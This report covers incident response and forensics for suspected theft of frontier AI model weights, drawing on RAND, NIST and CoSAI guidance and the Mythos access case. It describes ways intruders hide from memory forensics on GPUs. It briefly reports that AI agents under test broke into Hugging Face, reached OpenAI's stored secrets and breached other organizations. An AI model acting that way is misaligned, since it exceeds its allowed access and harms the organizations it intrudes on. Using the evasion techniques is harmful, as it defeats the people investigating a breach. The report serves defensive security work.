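# Incident Response and Forensics for Suspected Theft of Frontier Model Weights

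## What a suspected theft of model weights is and what an investigation must settle

A suspected theft of model weights is a security incident in which an AI developer has reason to think that someone copied the files holding a trained model without permission. The suspicion may start with an alarm on a storage server, an engineer's account logging in at an odd hour, or a call from an intelligence service. Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from a breach. Forensics is the part of that work that reconstructs events from the traces they left on machines and networks. Both are well established in banking, government and software. Frontier AI developers, whose models match or exceed the best of their time, are unusual in the asset they must protect. Model weights are very expensive to produce and remain useful to a thief even after the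 developer has fixed every security flaw.

### The files and where copies sit

Model weights are the numbers a large language model learns in training, when an algorithm works through enormous amounts of text and adjusts each number slightly, over and over, until the model's outputs become useful. The model's code is fairly short and sets out the order in which a computer multiplies and adds. Together, the weights and code are enough to run the model. The Beijing company Moonshot published the full weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, Moonshot's documentation puts that model at 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. They take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, or 5.6 terabytes at two.

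Training runs last for weeks or months and machines fail along the way, so developers save their progress in checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training, often with the data that the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) needs to continue. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two further numbers for every weight, so a full training checkpoint can be about three times the size of the weights alone. The extra data is useful to someone who wants to continue training where the developer stopped, but it isn't needed to run the model.

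A developer usually holds many copies of a model's weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, identified five environments in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on finished models, deployment for the company's own use, deployment behind a public interface, and deployment at another organisation that runs the model itself. During training, thousands of machines write checkpoints to one shared storage system, and backups are kept elsewhere. Each group of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, loads a full copy into the memory of its accelerator chips. Researchers also keep copies in their working areas, some altered by further training and some compressed to fit on less hardware.

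Partners' clouds hold still more, and the developer can see less of what happens there. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a British parliamentary committee that the company does not always control a model when someone else provides it, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. He was talking about switching models off, but the same limit applies to reading the logs on partners' machines.

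RAND lists extra, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack route, because a thief who finds one can bypass the defences around the others. An investigation therefore starts with an inventory, since a developer that doesn't know how many copies exist can't establish that none were accessed.

### Why the owner cannot cancel a stolen copy

Exfiltration means moving data out of the owner's control without permission. When the data are model weights, the owner cannot reverse it. A stolen password stops working once the owner changes the record on the server that checks it, but stolen weights run on any suitable hardware without the owner's involvement.

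OpenAI conceded a similar point in a letter of 20 October 2026 to the governor of California, who had asked for ideas for further safeguards for powerful AI. The company favoured mandatory shutdown mechanisms but noted, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on other people's infrastructure. A developer may also be unable to switch off a stolen copy of a closed model, and may not know where it is.

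A thief who steals a finished model avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that generating text with a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures date from 2024 and models have grown since, but the gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact amounts. Besides computing power, the thief needs the model's architecture, the design of its layers and connections, which RAND thought it possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy also lacks the developer's surrounding safeguards, such as filters on requests, account bans and monitoring for misuse.

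### Events that resemble weight theft

Press reports and politicians use "stealing a model" to mean several different things, and a developer has to work out early which one it faces.

The most common case in the news is distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without taking the weights. Mahmood (2026), in testimony for a hearing of the House of Representatives' select committee on China, said that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts, query an American model in bulk, and train their own systems on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, a figure that Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) repeats. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which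 a busy honest customer could reach. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of 20 November, concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. Even if correct, that finding is not evidence that anybody took weights.

Model extraction is a more borderline case of weight theft. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats it separately from exfiltration. The attacker queries the public interface or measures side effects of the computation, then tries to extract or replicate the model from the results. RAND included both extraction and distillation in its list of 38 attack routes because its study covered mimicry of weights as well as theft. The distinction from exfiltration matters to an investigator because extraction and distillation leave their traces in customer accounts and query records,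 while the storage logs will look normal.

Unauthorised use of a model through its interface is simpler. Criminals obtain a customer's access key and use it heavily or resell it, which UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) calls LLMjacking. The weights stay in place, and the company that issued the key can cancel it.

Theft of source code or research notes is harder to establish than theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier study to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas insights are spread across laptops, chat channels, documents and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. Insights are also valuable in their own right.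 Better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a developer that confirms the theft of a model's weights should assume it has lost some of its know-how as well. A developer that discovers its code was stolen has reason to check the storage where it keeps the weights.

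### Four questions

Once the event looks like theft of the weights themselves, investigators have to determine whether anyone reached the weights, whether anyone copied them out of the developer's systems, whether the intruder is still inside those systems, and who the intruder was. Each question requires different evidence, and the answers rarely arrive at the same time.

Investigators determine whether an intruder reached the weights from access records on storage systems, the systems that hold encryption keys, and the servers that run the model. A single log entry can show that the intruder reached them. A finding that the intruder did not is only as reliable as the logging, which must cover every copy of the weights for the whole dwell time, the period between the intruder's entry and its discovery. RAND's benchmarks include an access log at the lowest security level, logging of all sensitive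 interactions at the second, and hardware protection of the logs at the fourth, which makes sense if one expects an intruder who can edit records.

It is harder to establish whether the weights left, because legitimate software reads the files all the time, and a server that restarts may load the entire model. Investigators have to examine egress, the data leaving a network or facility, whether permitted or not, and determine whether it included the model. RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for the defender, since terabytes are easier to notice than a stolen document, but size helps little against an employee who carries out a drive. Early statements about what left also tend to be wrong. According to UA.News, the hosting company Fireworks AI told partners on 2 November 2026 of a break-in that it believed had affected only synthetic test data, warned on 6 November that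 real customer records might have leaked, and confirmed the list only on 8 November.

Investigators can never prove that the intruder is gone, only report that they have found nothing more. Finding one planted program or misused account does not show that it was the only one. RAND noted that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who settle in for the long term, go undiscovered for years. Yet the developer needs a working answer about whether the intruder is still inside more urgently than any other, because an intruder with access to staff email can follow the investigation and may still be copying files.

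Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion. It usually comes last in an investigation because a developer sees only its own machines, while the evidence that identifies an attacker often lies in other victims' networks or in intelligence files. Even an employee's name in the logs doesn't establish that an insider was responsible, because an outsider using that employee's stolen credentials would appear under the same name.

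After a breach, the public may learn what the intruders reached but not whether they took data or who they were, as a case outside the AI industry shows. In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered an intrusion into an unclassified system that analysts use for public and commercially available information. According to press coverage summarised in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the intruders disrupted that network without touching classified systems, and the matter had "been resolved". Officials had not said whether data had left the system or who was responsible, although people familiar with the investigation said that early signs pointed to China. The agencies may know more than they have announced.

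### Suspects, and RAND's scale of attackers

RAND grouped attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), based on what their operations can do, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given level can probably withstand operations in the category with the same number.

| Level | Operations it should withstand | Who might run them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
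| SL2 | Opportunistic professional work of moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-level services (OC4) | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable services (OC5) | A handful of operations by the strongest states |

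RAND built the scale for planning defences, but an investigator can also use it to infer who might have carried out an attack. Each category includes all the abilities of those below it, so a crude method rules out nobody. A state service may well prefer a stolen password to a rare exploit. But RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack routes probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5, so traces of one of those eight would point strongly towards a state. A company at SL2 cannot assume its defences rule out its staff, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

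The upper end of the scale has weaker support. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024.

Suspects differ in motive and access as well as capacity. An outside criminal usually wants money and may try extortion or a sale. A state service has reason to keep quiet and stay inside the developer's systems. An insider may not need to break in, and the routes RAND lists include bribing or blackmailing staff and placing a candidate in a job. A supplier can be the culprit, but more often attackers use its software, its equipment or its access to the developer's information without its knowledge. The fifth kind of suspect, which has no row in the table, is an AI agent,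 a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though AI companies had suffered other breaches. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but in those cases the owner had already shared the files with outsiders. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI reached partially built AI models in some cases, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup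 Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting.

The absence of a confirmed case is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Criminals who want a ransom or a buyer tend to make themselves known. But many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the victims and governments involved had never disclosed the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks the experts knew of.

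On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and an account of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, reported his argument that a theft by China could erase the American lead in AI and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. Alper also wrote that few cases of stolen weights were known, a looser claim than the finding of Bengio and colleagues. None of the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

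Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, have put similar questions to nine companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and the younger laboratories Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked how each company detects Chinese espionage, handles insider risk, secures sensitive model information and alerts the government to a threat, according to Traders Union's *Senate Judiciary leaders press AI companies to tighten safeguards against Chinese espionage*. No company appears to have published a reply to either set of letters by late November 2026. Khanna, as a member of the minority, could not compel an answer, and companies could reply privately.

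## Response playbooks and who decides in the first hours

A developer that suspects a theft has to act before it can answer any of the four questions. The people on duty must decide whether to wake an executive, disconnect a storage system or keep quiet until they know more. Security teams prepare with playbooks, which are written procedures that assign steps and decisions for one kind of incident. No public playbook appears to cover the theft of a frontier model's weights from start to finish, although existing guidance covers many of the steps.

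### The NIST standard

In the United States, the usual starting point is Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the federal standards agency, which is voluntary for private companies. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is a rewrite that replaced the August 2012 edition.

The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that this cycle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so lessons need to be applied before it ends. Revision 3 therefore follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk.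 Govern (policy and roles), Identify (knowing one's assets and risks) and Protect (safeguards) cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. A category called Improvement collects lessons from all six functions as they arise.

Revision 3 contains less practical instruction than one might expect, on the grounds that response techniques change too often for a single publication to keep up. It states what an organisation should have, such as a policy recording which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, but leaves the organisation to decide the content, including which roles those are. For worked playbooks, it refers readers to a 2021 set that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal civilian agencies.

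Their advice on ranking incidents needs care when the asset is a model. The factors they suggest include how critical the asset is, how far the incident disrupts operations, what happened to the data, how far the attacker has got and whether the organisation can recover. Copying a checkpoint does not disrupt operations, and no recovery plan can undo it. A company that ranked incidents mainly by disruption would therefore rank the theft of its best model below a login outage.

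### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the NIST guidance to AI systems. The coalition is an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open. The framework maps its advice to NIST's six functions. Its detailed workflow follows much the same four phases that NIST had just retired, but this does no harm.

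Its treatment of model theft is thin. The coalition puts theft and extraction in one category, defined as the unauthorised duplication or stealing of weights and architecture, and gives the example of someone reverse engineering a chatbot to replicate its behaviour. A responder who followed that example would look in the query records, which is the wrong place if someone copied the files. The coalition also lists 12 attributes that AI systems should log, including the user's identity, the prompt, the output and the number of tokens, but none of them records how many bytes a machine read from storage or sent out of the network.

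The framework contains two role matrices in a common format that marks who does each task, who answers for it, who advises and who is only informed. One covers the upkeep of playbooks, and the other covers five activities during an incident. An incident commander answers for declaring the incident, taking the model offline and the final report. AI engineers do most of the work and answer for the technical investigation. Legal staff answer for external communications. The coalition offers the matrix as an example to adapt, and it would need substantial changes for a weight theft. It has no column for security analysts, and it assigns the investigation to engineers, the group most likely to have legitimate access to the weights and so to include an insider.

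The coalition recommends writing the playbooks in CACAO, a structured format standardized by OASIS that software can run and people can follow by hand. CACAO has eight playbook types: attack (for simulated attacks), detection, engagement (decoys and deception), investigation, mitigation, notification, prevention and remediation. Each playbook is a set of steps, which also come in eight types. Two mark the start and the end. An action step runs commands or gives a person a task, a playbook-action step calls another playbook, and a parallel step runs several branches at once. The "if", "while" and "switch" steps choose or repeat a path according to a condition.

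Five of the coalition's six sample playbooks deal with attackers who corrupt what a model learns, reads or remembers. Only the other one, on stolen cloud credentials, would apply to a weight theft. It follows the pattern of the 2019 Capital One breach, in which an intruder tricked a misconfigured firewall into fetching temporary credentials from the cloud provider's internal service, then used them to copy about 30 gigabytes from over 700 storage areas. Capital One's logs recorded the activity, but the bank learned of it from an outsider. Under the sample playbook, responders look for such behaviour, isolate the affected machine, disable its keys and alert the security team. They also remove excessive permissions, audit the storage logs for the volume, time and destination of any data taken, notify regulators and customers, and document the incident.

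A developer whose weights sit in cloud storage could start from that sequence, but it would have to fill several gaps:

- Responders isolate the machine before anybody copies its memory, although the coalition's own guidance elsewhere calls for forensic copies first.
- The only decision comes at the beginning. Whatever the storage audit finds, the next step is to notify regulators and customers.
- It has no severity levels and no one with authority to approve a drastic step.
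- It leaves out intelligence agencies, channels the intruder can't read, and training runs in progress.

The coalition names "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook worth having, but its library doesn't include one. Five of its six sample playbooks, including the one on cloud credentials, use a playbook type ("incident-response") and a step type ("decision") that are missing from the coalition's own lists. Software that enforces the standard would probably reject them, so they are better read as outlines.

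### What CISA and MITRE add

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It is mainly a guide to voluntarily sharing information about attacks on AI systems with the agency and its partners, and it includes checklists of the details to send. It helps a developer that has already decided to call the government make that first call useful, but it offers little help with that decision or with containment.

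MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE lists exfiltration through a model's query interface, which includes extraction, separately from exfiltration "via cyber means", which covers a copied checkpoint. For the second, it refers readers to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary intrusion techniques. Responders can use the two entries to label a case early and describe it to outsiders in familiar terms. Most of the detail they need to hunt an intruder is in ATT&CK, and the coalition's analysis of the Capital One breach uses ATT&CK's numbering even though it appears under an ATLAS heading.

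### Signals that open a case

A playbook for weight theft can combine these parts, beginning with a short list of signals that always open a case. Reasonable candidates are:

- an account or machine reads a checkpoint and no scheduled job explains it;
- an unexpected service asks for the key that decrypts the weights;
- a copy of the weights turns up somewhere the inventory doesn't list;
- an unusually large transfer leaves a network that holds weights;
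- logging stops on a machine that holds them;
- an outsider says that something is wrong.

Reports from outsiders deserve more attention than they usually get. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give third parties a way to report possible incidents and to take the reports seriously. An incident at another developer can also be a reason to check one's own systems. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models under test had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Two of the three had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. These intrusions were by a developer's models and involved no theft of weights, but they show how long a victim can go without knowing.

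### A severity ladder

Nelson and colleagues recommend declaring an incident when events meet preset criteria, which responders may apply to assumed facts as well as known ones. The proposed ladder below applies that advice to model weights, but it has not been tested in any published incident.

| Severity | What investigators have found | Who leads | First moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unexplained read | Something read a checkpoint, and no approved job accounts for it | Analyst on duty | Save the logs; phone the account's owner; start a one-hour clock |
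| 2. Unauthorised access | Someone without permission reached a system that holds weights or their keys | Incident lead | Declare an incident; move to private channels; check every other copy |
| 3. Possible copy | Someone without permission read the weights, and the evidence can't rule out that they left | Incident lead and security chief | Cut egress from weight storage; call the government; ask the named executive about the training run |
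| 4. Confirmed copy | Investigators matched a transfer to the weights, or found the files elsewhere | Chief executive | Protect the remaining models; start the legal, government and public plans |

Two rules would make the severity ladder work when information is scarce. A read of the weights that nobody has explained within an hour moves up to severity 2. If gaps in the logs prevent investigators from telling whether the weights left the developer's systems, they treat the case as severity 3.

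The hour is based on how long the weights take to transfer. Kimi K3 in its 2.8-terabyte form would cross a fully used 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 37 minutes and a 1-gigabit line in a little over six hours, so a team that waits for the morning meeting will often be too late. But legitimate software reads checkpoints constantly, and most unexplained reads will turn out to come from a forgotten script. A Severity 1 response therefore has to take little effort and disturb few people, or staff will learn to ignore it.

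Severity 3 calls for the most forceful containment, because someone may still be copying the files. At severity 4 the thief already has them, so cutting the network mainly protects other models.

### Communications the intruder cannot read

From severity 2, the team should move to phones and accounts that don't depend on the company's login system, because the intruder may be reading staff email and chat. Staff set these up and hand them out beforehand, along with a printed contact list. Nelson and colleagues accept a paper logbook as a record of an investigation and say only authorised people should see incident records. They also suggest that organisations consider opening tickets automatically for certain alerts. That is sensible for most incidents, but here it could reveal the investigation to anyone who can read the ticket system, possibly including the thief.

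The group should stay small, with members chosen according to who could have stolen the weights. If the signal points to an employee's account, human resources and lawyers need to know early, and someone outside the employee's team should read the logs. AI agents that can search company mail and documents should lose that access until the incident is over, since agents have already reached stored secrets at OpenAI.

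### Who may cut egress, stop a run and call the government

The playbook needs to name a person and a deputy for each of these powers, both reachable at any hour. If it assigns the powers only to "leadership", responders won't know whom to call on a Sunday night.

Cutting egress should require the least seniority of any containment decision. The incident lead on duty could close outbound connections from weight storage for up to four hours without approval, after which the security chief would extend or lift the cut. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering a measure's duration when choosing it, and a short limit reduces the harm from a mistaken cut. An executive should decide whether to cut off inference servers, because doing so would stop the service that customers pay for. Where weights are stored in a partner's cloud, the developer may be unable to cut the connections itself. Nelson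 and colleagues say contracts should define each side's authority to act, and suggest authorising cloud providers to contain certain incidents automatically.

Stopping a training run costs more, and whether to do it is a separate question with its own trade-offs. The playbook must name one executive to make that decision, preferably someone whose results don't depend on the run. Anthropic acted on suspicion when it halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts. It did not identify all three break-ins until the next day.

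Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people contact the authorities according to criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. Getting that approval in the middle of the night could take hours, so management can give it in advance for any incident at severity 3 or above. The caller should already have met the officials they would contact.

In a CACAO playbook, a "switch" step would select the path by severity, a parallel step would save logs and memory during preparations to cut connections, and manual action steps would cover the decisions that people must make. The software can safely automate any action that staff can reverse within minutes.

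### A triage example: access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen, and the group also gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

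One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the others reportedly guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past naming habits, which they knew from data hackers had stolen from the AI training company Mercor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* added that the group kept to harmless tasks such as building websites to avoid notice, and that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. Both articles relay Bloomberg's reporting, so they add little independent confirmation.

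Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

None of this is a report that anyone copied the weights, although one headline used the word "leaked". A responder would still want to find out whether anyone did, and four questions would largely settle it.

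The most important question is whether the vendor's environment contained the weights, which is unclear from the published reports. A web address normally leads to a server that takes requests and returns text, so someone who guesses the address can use the model but doesn't obtain its weights. But RAND's five environments include deployment at an outside organisation that runs the model itself. If the vendor held the weights, Anthropic's assurance about its own systems would not settle whether they were safe.

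The second question is whether the contractor's account could only send prompts or could also read storage and request decryption keys. The third is how much data went out. A handful of people chatting for two weeks would produce megabytes of text, whereas a large model's weights take up terabytes. The fourth is whether disabling the contractor's account would cut the group off. If so, the group was relying on servers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, although a copy could still exist.

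The outside report opens the case at severity 1 on the ladder. If the vendor held weights or keys, the case moves to severity 2. If not, it leaves the ladder and is treated as misused access. Responders then cancel the credentials and read the query logs, and the coalition's list of attributes becomes useful. The public facts fit misused access better than weight theft. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a Discord group had got in, China already had too, but he was inferring this and offered no evidence about the files.

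The group reportedly still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry, so it is unclear how the access ended or whether the group reached any other model.

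## Preserving evidence on GPU servers, containers and shared storage

An analyst who sees an unexplained read of a checkpoint starts by saving the logs, but the machines hold much more evidence, some of which lasts only while a program is running. Volatile evidence is data that a machine loses when someone switches it off, restarts it or reuses it. Investigators collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with what will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer, they collect memory, running processes and network connections first, then disks, and finally backups, which will probably last longest.

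*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order for preserving evidence from AI systems, starting with the system's runtime state, followed by the text the model is working on, logs, the documents it can look up, the model files and the training records. Its running example is a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, so the order favours evidence of what a model did. Copying the weights doesn't change the model's behaviour, so in a theft investigation the server's network connections matter far more than the text the model was processing at the time.

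For a training node, one of the servers in a training cluster, the order might look like this:

| Where the evidence sits | What it may contain | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Weights and optimizer data in use; any code an intruder runs on the chip | End of the process; a GPU reset |
| Host memory (the server's ordinary RAM) | Keys, typed commands, malware that never touched a disk, the GPU driver's records | A restart; reuse by other programs |
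| Running processes and connections | Programs, their owners, and the addresses they connect to | Process exit, sometimes within seconds |
| Container layers | Tools and scripts an intruder added | Removal of the container |
| Local disks | System logs, temporary files, checkpoints on their way to shared storage | Clean-up after a job; reinstallation |
| Shared storage | Checkpoints, home directories, access logs | Expiry rules; routine deletion of old checkpoints |

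Responders should depart from this order in two places. They should list processes and connections before copying any memory, because listing them takes only seconds. They can also copy host memory before GPU memory, unless investigators suspect that the intruder ran code on the GPU itself. GPU memory is the most volatile layer, but on a training node it mostly contains numbers that the developer also has in its checkpoints.

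### What host memory reveals about a GPU

Standard Linux tools for copying memory skip the address ranges that belong to devices such as GPUs. In *The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics*, Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani (2015) tested how much an investigator misses as a result. They wrote small malicious programs that used four hiding techniques and ran them on Linux with the GPU built into an Intel Haswell processor. They then checked whether an investigator could still tell from host memory alone which processes were using the GPU, what code they ran on it, and which parts of memory that code could reach.

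| Hiding technique | Access the attacker needs | Processes | Code | Reachable memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switch off the watchdog that stops long GPU tasks | Administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kill the process that started the task | Administrator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alter the GPU's page table | Administrator with knowledge of the driver | Yes | Yes | No |
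| Kill the process and erase the driver's record of the task | Administrator with knowledge of the driver | No | No | No |

A GPU has its own page table, which translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. Balzarotti and his co-authors changed an entry in this table to make GPU code overwrite an unrelated program's memory, including parts marked read-only. The operating system's page table still pointed to a harmless buffer. In their last experiment, the task kept running on the GPU with no corresponding process or driver record.

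Some of the "yes" answers also depend on software that can interpret the driver's internal records, which a manufacturer may not document. The Intel chip was a fairly easy case because it uses the server's ordinary memory. Balzarotti and colleagues expected that investigators would be able to recover less of this information from graphics cards with their own memory, which include every data-centre GPU.

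Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024), in *A step in a new direction*, started with host memory and worked towards the GPU. In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. Bowen and colleagues used this code to work out how the driver lays out its records in memory, and wrote plugins for Volatility, a widely used open-source program for analysing memory images. Their test machines had an RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer card, and version 525 of the driver. Among 14,447 named locations in the open-source driver, their tool found all 171 record types they had verified by hand, plus 19 false matches. It found 193 matches in the closed-source version, but they had no verified list to check them against.

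The most useful record for a theft inquiry would be the GPU driver's accounting data, which list the processes that used the GPU, including finished ones, with their start and end times. The feature is off by default, and Bowen and his co-authors found no way to enable it in the open-source modules. A developer that wants this history must therefore set up logging before an incident, either in the driver or in its own software, which would have to log every process that opens a GPU.

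Neither group tested a data-centre GPU, and there are two reasons to expect different results on one. On an H100, Nvidia's data-centre chip of 2022, a small processor on the GPU does much of the resource management, so some of the records may never reach host memory. Network cards in training clusters can also read GPU memory directly, through a feature Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA, so an intruder could send weights off a node without leaving any of them in host memory. Flow records, which log the endpoints, time and volume of a network connection, might still show the transfer. No published forensic study appears to have tried this.

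In 2015 the only GPU malware known outside laboratories mined bitcoin. In 2024 Bowen and colleagues still knew of none that hid in GPU memory, although someone had offered a working demonstration on a hacker forum in 2021. An intruder with administrator rights on a training node has easier ways to copy a checkpoint. Hiding malware in GPU memory makes more sense for a state service that wants to stay for a year, so a clean host-memory image does more to rule out a criminal than a top-end intelligence agency.

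### Copying the GPU's own memory

Older research suggested that an investigator might recover data from a GPU after a program had finished. In *Data remanence and digital forensic investigation for CUDA Graphics Processing Units*, Bellekens, Paul and colleagues (2015) implemented ways to extract data left by earlier programs in three types of GPU memory. They did this on various cards and under three versions of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on its GPUs, and proposed a procedure for forensic examiners. They treated the leftover data mainly as a security vulnerability, since the next user of a shared GPU could read it too.

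Manufacturers have since closed many such holes, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences. But *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a remaining flaw that let one program read what another had left in a GPU's local memory, enough to eavesdrop on a language model's responses. Local memory is a working area on the chip, far too small to hold a model's weights. An investigator who arrives after the job has ended should expect to find little or nothing in GPU memory, so a capture plan has to work while the process is still running.

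Nobody appears to have published a tested method for taking a full image of a current data-centre GPU. Bowen and his co-authors left GPU memory images to future work, noting that existing tools run as ordinary programs, which disturbs host memory and possibly the GPU memory they are meant to copy. Nvidia wrote a driver patch for a forensic competition in 2015 that took a complete image from inside the operating system, but it worked only with driver version 343.13.

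### Confidential computing shuts out the investigator too

Confidential computing protects a program's data from whoever controls the physical machine, such as a cloud provider's administrators. The main processor encrypts the host memory of a confidential virtual machine, and the virtual machine and an Nvidia GPU encrypt the data they exchange. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) showed in experiments on an H100 that the GPU's own memory is not encrypted. The data there are in plain text because the chip has to compute on them, and a firewall keeps the host from reading them.

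In one test of the firewall, the host read the GPU's entire 16 MB block of control registers, about 4.2 million fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value and most of the rest returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error and only 1,042 fields (0.02%) returned another value. The firewall also blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory. The GPU can erase that memory when a program frees it, and a reset wipes the memory and deletes the session keys before the host can read them.

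Someone investigating from outside the virtual machine would therefore get encrypted host memory, encrypted traffic and many zeros. Gu and colleagues could still follow the status of commands between the driver and the GPU, because much of the accompanying metadata was unencrypted. They also found that large transfers took measurably longer than small ones. They reported both as flaws to Nvidia, which may fix them, so these flaws are a poor basis for a forensic procedure.

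Inside the virtual machine, an investigator with administrator rights can still copy memory. This works for a developer that controls its own virtual machines, unless the intruder also gains administrator rights. Malware can then feed false data to the capture tool or erase its traces while the tool runs, and according to *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025), no purely software-based method can guarantee a reliable copy. The cloud provider could copy an ordinary virtual machine's memory from outside, beyond the intruder's reach, but confidential computing prevents this.

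Confidential computing is probably still worth having, since the same barrier stops an intruder who controls the host from reading the weights out of memory. But a developer that uses it should build a capture tool into the virtual machine's image and rehearse with it before deployment. Gu and his co-authors tested with a single GPU because their platform did not yet support more, so their results don't directly cover an eight-GPU training node.

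### Containers and schedulers

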